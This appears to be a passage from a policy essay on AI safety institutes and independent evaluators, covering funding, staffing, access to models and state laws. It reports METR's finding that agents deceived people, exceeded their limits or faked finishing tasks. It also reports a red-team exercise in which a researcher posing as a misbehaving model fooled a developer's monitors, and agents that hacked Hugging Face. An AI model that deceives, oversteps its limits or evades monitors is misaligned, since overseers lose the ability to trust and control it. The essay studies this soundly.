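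The AI Security Institute has regularly released research software. Its *Blog* records the release of Inspect in April 2024 and, that November, of Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In October 2025 the institute released ControlArena, for experiments on restraining AI systems that might misbehave. It published parts of its wider research software in June 2026.

Independent testers already use Inspect, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that making it the industry standard would take sustained government support. Because Inspect is open source, independent groups could keep using it if ministers lost interest, but someone would have to take over the maintenance. If many organizations rely on Inspect, a flaw in it could also produce the same wrong result at several that believe they are checking each other.

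These tools could help people who work on catastrophic risk even if the institute stopped that work, which makes them one of its most durable contributions. Nobody has published an estimate of how many hours they have saved.

### Where the staff came from

Hiring a researcher from OpenAI adds to the work done outside companies, while hiring one from a nonprofit may only move that work into government. The institute's best-known recruits mostly came from AI companies or from elsewhere in government. Jade Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Adam Beaumont, the former interim director, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

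The AI Security Institute says its technical staff have experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but does not say what share came from each. The shares matter because ten senior researchers would be a small loss to Google but might be a third of a nonprofit's staff.

The clearest known loss to an independent group came when Paul Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined the American institute. METR, which began at the center, has kept expanding its work, so his move doesn't seem to have held it back much, though nobody can know what he would have done outside government.

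The British institute can't outbid AI companies, so it relies on people who care about the work, and many nonprofits want to hire the same people. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, The Star reported. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

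Some recruits call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Depending on where they go next, the institute will have trained them for independent work at nonprofits or for jobs at companies it tests, such as Anthropic and Google.

Even those who stay may still help independent groups. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for jobs on one of its teams, says recruits may work with the research nonprofits METR and FAR.

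### Access to models

More public evidence exists about access to models than about donors or staff, and most of it suggests that government institutes have not crowded out independent work. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since. The British government began testing models before release in October 2023 at the earliest, so its testing probably did not cause METR's apparent loss of access.

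METR's access then improved while governments were also testing models. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the public testing times and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of them.

| Model and release date | Independent testers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR: 6 days | No time listed |
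| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | No time listed |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks | No time listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research: under a week | Britain: under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No time listed | Britain: 8 days; US: a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research: no time listed | Britain: 3 working days; US: a week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | No time listed |

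Developers often keep testing times private, so a blank doesn't mean that nobody tested the model. Most of the known times are well short of the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate. The British institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the model because proper experiments would have taken too long. Since both groups were short of time, a developer's hurry to launch explains this better than competition between testers does.

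For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access "unprecedented". By then both governments had been testing models for more than a year, which evidently hadn't stopped developers from giving a nonprofit this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list American nonprofits among the British institute's growing competition.

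But independent evaluators' access is as fragile as the institutes' own. Apollo Research (2026) says that several companies have voluntarily given some outside evaluators access. A government could unintentionally end that access by insisting on evaluating first.

Something like this happened to the British institute in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's request to withhold new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the reason was that "they're American companies". Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and was coordinating with the US government on wider access, so independent testers outside that set also had to wait. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic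 could withhold new AI models*).

The administration later reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials completed a voluntary testing framework in August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it leaves room for independent testers. The US government now has the means to crowd out independent work by controlling access to models, but it is still conjecture that this is happening.

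### What politicians believe

In February 2026 David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "strong safety foundations" had put the country in a position to start benefiting from AI. The remark could reflect a belief that the institute had dealt with the danger, but it could also be standard language for an AI summit, and Lammy added that the work had to continue.

The suspicion is more serious about the law that the Labour Party promised and never introduced. Ministers may have decided that voluntary testing was enough, but they may also have worried about growth or relations with Washington. No public document shows that the institute's existence was the reason. In November 2026 the institute had the opposite effect, when its directors' letter about loss of control helped Andy Burnham argue for an international agreement.

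The institute has also made the subject more respectable. Transformer called the Alignment Project's launch an endorsement of the "legitimacy" and urgency of the alignment problem. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Some applicants, such as the economists Bergemann and Morris, might never have applied to a small AI safety charity. Governments also appear to want independent expertise, since METR is a partner of the British institute, a member of NIST's consortium and a technical adviser to the EU AI Office.

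Legitimacy has a drawback when the same people take part in both government and independent work. The AI Security Institute lists Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, as advisers to the Alignment Project. Bengio's own nonprofit won one of the project's grants. The institute says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so the overlap is not evidence of favoritism. But the field is small, and few people in it know enough to criticize a government institute and don't also advise it, work with it or receive its money.

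Some US policy experts clearly don't think the government has the problem under control. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote that safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose. That overlooks the government's own tests, though few of the US results are public. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers, and pay them from voluntary company fees. If it worked, the clearinghouse would have a negative c, because its purpose would be to increase independent testing.

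### Data that would settle the question

Nobody has measured c for any AI safety institute. Funders, developers and the institutes themselves hold most of the necessary records.

| Possible effect | Records needed | Result that would suggest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Donors give less | Large funders' AI safety grants since 2020, and their reasons for refusals | Funders turn down groups because a government does similar work |
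| Staff leave independent groups | Previous and next employers of the institutes' technical staff | Many arrive from nonprofits and few leave for them |
| Developers give less access | Dates and depth of access for every outside tester of every major model | Independent testers lose time when a government starts testing |
| Politicians lose interest | Debates and internal papers about abandoned AI bills | Ministers cite the institute as a reason not to legislate |

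It is easier to test whether the Alignment Project's grants add anything. The institute knows who submitted the 41 shortlisted proposals that received no grant, and could ask them whether they found other money and did the work anyway. If most did, the stronger applicants who won grants would probably have managed too, and the grants mainly replaced other funding. If most abandoned their projects, the grants probably made more of a difference, although some of those proposals may have been weaker.

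## How independent AI safety organizations have responded

Independent AI safety organizations could not stop the renaming of the British and American institutes, and they disagreed about what to do next. Some work with the renamed bodies or lobby to protect and fund them. Others have set up their own testing, sought binding laws in American states, or turned to protests and lawsuits. Many do several of these at once. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is a partner of the British institute, tests models inside AI companies, and gives evidence to Congress.

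### Working with the renamed bodies

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for analyzing private data, signed its research agreement with CAISI in March 2026. The two are trying to remove a common obstacle to testing. A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its model, and a government tester doesn't want the developer to see secret questions about weapons. OpenMined's PySyft software lets a researcher send an analysis to the organization holding the private data, which runs it and returns only the results it approves. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to use such methods when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential.

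If this works, outside evaluators could test models that developers would otherwise refuse to share. But other people would find it hard to check tests they cannot see. NIST's example of a use for the research is measuring AI's effect on productivity, so work on catastrophic risk may benefit little. NIST had listed no results from the agreement by late November.

METR is closer to the British institute, which is one of its donors. METR also has a small contract to help the EU AI Office develop methods for assessing loss of control. The contract gives independent expertise to a regulator that can fine companies, which is a real gain. The British funding is more awkward, because METR would be a natural critic if the institute gave up its work on loss of control.

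### Lobbying to protect and fund the American center

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the change when the American institute was first renamed. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He praised the center's focus on security vulnerabilities and on risks from both American and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority.

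This was sensible politics, because Republicans had just inherited a body created under Joe Biden and Carson gave them a reason to keep it. But he did not mention that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had dropped autonomy from the list of risks, and ARI will find it harder to demand that autonomy be restored after calling the new mandate a continuation. The center has survived, and a House committee voted unanimously to put it into law, though nobody can say how much ARI contributed to its survival. It still has about $10 million a year and no power over developers, so Carson has not yet got the resources or authority he wanted for it.

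The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants a much bigger institution. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center. An outside organization, often a university or nonprofit, runs such a center under a long-term government contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

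The main attraction of the laboratory FAS describes is that it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. The laboratory could also offer the freedom to publish. Congress would fund it through appropriations. FAS describes a small version with dozens of staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Even the small version would cost several times the American center's funding.

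Public money and an outside operator would make the laboratory independent of AI companies. They would protect it less from the government, since Commerce would choose the operator and set the research goals. FAS acknowledges that similar laboratories have suffered from mission creep, and that there have been concerns about micromanagement at the Energy Department's laboratories. It suggests that Commerce set only the goals and let the scientists choose the methods.

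FAS also promoted the laboratory as a way to serve Donald Trump's AI agenda, including exports and American leadership in standards. Research on controlling AI appears only as one of the priorities in his AI Action Plan. A laboratory founded on these terms could do good work on loss of control, but a commerce secretary could later cut that work without breaking any founding promise.

### Testing inside the companies

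METR has done some of the work that Lutnick left off the center's list. In a pilot study at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it looked for conditions that would allow a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected the agents to get better at this within months.

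Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it would be very hard for a current model to do the same when the company can read its reasoning.

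METR acknowledged that any of the four companies in the pilot could have quit without the public finding out. It also admitted that its need for good relations with developers made it slower to challenge redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solid nor especially relevant.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, responded on 18 September with an open letter that more than 100 people signed. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum asks every frontier developer to host several organizations with different expertise. It also says evaluators should keep full control of what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

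Four weeks later, Anthropic gave a METR team what the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. But Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

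The table compares this arrangement with two earlier ones.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Best internal models, their raw reasoning and private information | Its own private information, but not the report | Some redactions, which METR noted if they were highly relevant |
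| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Anything, including publication | No redactions |
| Assessment inside Anthropic, October | Employee-like access | Private information, but not the report | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The middle row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the last from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Oddly, Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed entirely, but removed a great deal from the later one, which it could not veto. The most likely reason is that METR saw far more secret material the second time. Deeper access lets evaluators reach better conclusions, but they can show the public less of the evidence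 behind them.

In the October assessment, METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, a subject close to the recursive self-improvement that worried the British institute's directors. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. This is better than silence, but outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation of the undisclosed evidence.

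Few evaluators have this much access. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked time, which protected its credibility but left the public without a result. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face in October.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models.

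The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is smaller and newer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded it to press for outside audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). He and his coauthors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to employ 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's summary of the Fortune story. Its donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and a company that works on AI insurance. AVERI has so far worked to develop and promote a system of audits, so it needs less access to models than METR does.

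Coefficient Giving also gave $22.7 million to the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Donors are willing to pay for independent research, but when a few large donors support many of the groups in a field, all of those groups could be hurt if one donor changes its mind.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who criticizes the evaluators on his blog, thinks these ties already undermine their independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes staff who move between AI companies, charities linked to the effective altruism movement, and the evaluators. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the forum's rules on conflicts of interest. By his reading, the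 rules don't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and they allow an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the rules can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

Bak-Coleman regards the idea that AI will destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he was unlikely to approve of groups founded to study it. But his point about future access is right, and METR's account of its own pilot supports it. Job moves are harder to judge, because people who have worked at a frontier developer know where to look for problems, and excluding all of them would leave few qualified evaluators. A more practical rule would require evaluators to wait before joining a company they had assessed.

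The ties are also a political liability. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Evaluators with such associations could lose influence in Washington, where the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the center partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

Accenture is a commercial alternative. Anthropic announced their partnership on the same day as the forum's letter, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system" for funding independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it fits poorly with the letter's condition on other business with developers. Independence is also a concern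 for small nonprofits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many could come to depend financially on the companies they assess.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) for a federal clearinghouse that would collect voluntary fees from companies and choose their auditors. An auditor could then criticize a company without worrying that the company would hire someone more agreeable next time. FAS compares this with crash tests for cars and with accounting, where a board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

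Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But their own design has the same weakness, because a White House that can pressure an agency could also pressure the clearinghouse, for example to deny accreditation to an auditor it disliked. The fee is also voluntary, so a developer expecting a bad audit could stay out. Congress could make membership compulsory, but preventing White House pressure would require stronger protection for whoever runs the clearinghouse.

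The campaign for outside testing shows signs of working. In December 2025, Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* brought congressional staff and federal officials together to discuss independent evaluation. By the following September, companies that signed the White House's accord had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding such work. However, the accord is only a pledge, and the companies still choose which evaluators get access.

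### State laws

Some advocates pushed for binding state rules instead of waiting for Congress. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and protect whistleblowers. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

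SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident in which a model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also summarize the risks from models they use internally and send these summaries to the state. This requirement could cover some systems that the EU's research exemption may leave out.

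New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. FAS lists both laws, and one in Connecticut, among the reasons evaluation is becoming a core part of AI governance.

These laws give the public more information than the American center can demand, but they don't replace its testing. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. State officials also lack the classified knowledge about weapons that some tests require.

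Early compliance is encouraging. Anthropic published its plan in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The federal government is the bigger danger to state regulation. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the draft framework that Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026 would override those laws for three years.

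Some groups are therefore still pressing for a federal law that makes assessments mandatory. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* asks Congress to require regular assessments modeled on METR's pilot, with final reports that don't need company approval. Such a law would stop companies from quietly dropping out, which METR can't do by negotiation.

### Protests and lawsuits

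PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, relies on public pressure. It reports more than 15 protests in seven countries, over 100 other events and many meetings with politicians. It has no access to companies' models and no government grant to lose, so it can criticize anyone. The AI Now Institute was also outside the testing arrangements when it objected to the renaming of the British institute. But protesters can't test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, and PauseAI's protests haven't clearly led to any policy change.

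The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the government's secret framework for testing AI models. It reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

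### The dispute over security language

The case for using the government's new vocabulary rests mainly on Carson's argument that "innovation and security must go hand in hand." Politicians who distrust the word "safety" will still fund work against hackers and biological weapons, so security language keeps some of the worst risks on their agenda. The Center for AI Policy had objected that this language leaves out harms without a clear perpetrator, above all loss of control. Other objections are that security agencies keep secrets, and that governments that see AI as a national security contest will hurry to build it.

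The text of the American mandate supports the critics on loss of control, but practice has been more mixed. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and similar incidents across the industry. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gives the hearing's title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Senators on a homeland security committee were discussing loss of control, even though the hearing was framed around security.

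The word "attacks" may lead government institutes to the wrong remedy. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. This behavior looks more like a fault in training than an enemy's plan. Stronger defenses would limit the damage, but removing the cause would require better training, in which a security agency has little expertise.

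The objection about secrecy is stronger. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the secret standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes having the assessments checked by existing federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive new models early. Her plan would add a second set of experts while keeping the test questions secret, but the public would still have to trust both groups.

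Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants much more openness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she argues that the science of loss of control is too immature for evaluators to simply check companies' claims against a standard, so they need to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods, outside scientists with less to gain from speed could join the debate, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

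Her argument is more persuasive for loss of control than for weapons. Publishing a method for getting a model to design a pathogen helps attackers, while publishing how monitoring failed mostly helps people build better monitoring. Anthropic's redactions complicate this distinction, because the company said it feared the evidence would speed up its competitors. Publishing everything about how AI accelerates research could speed up the race, even if it also helped outsiders see how dangerous the race had become.

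Security language does not have to encourage an AI race. The directors of the AI Security Institute warned about loss of control, and Andy Burnham used their warning to argue for an international agreement. In Washington, though, even FAS pitched its national laboratory as a way to protect American leadership and counter foreign competition. An organization funded to help the country stay ahead will find it awkward to recommend slowing down.
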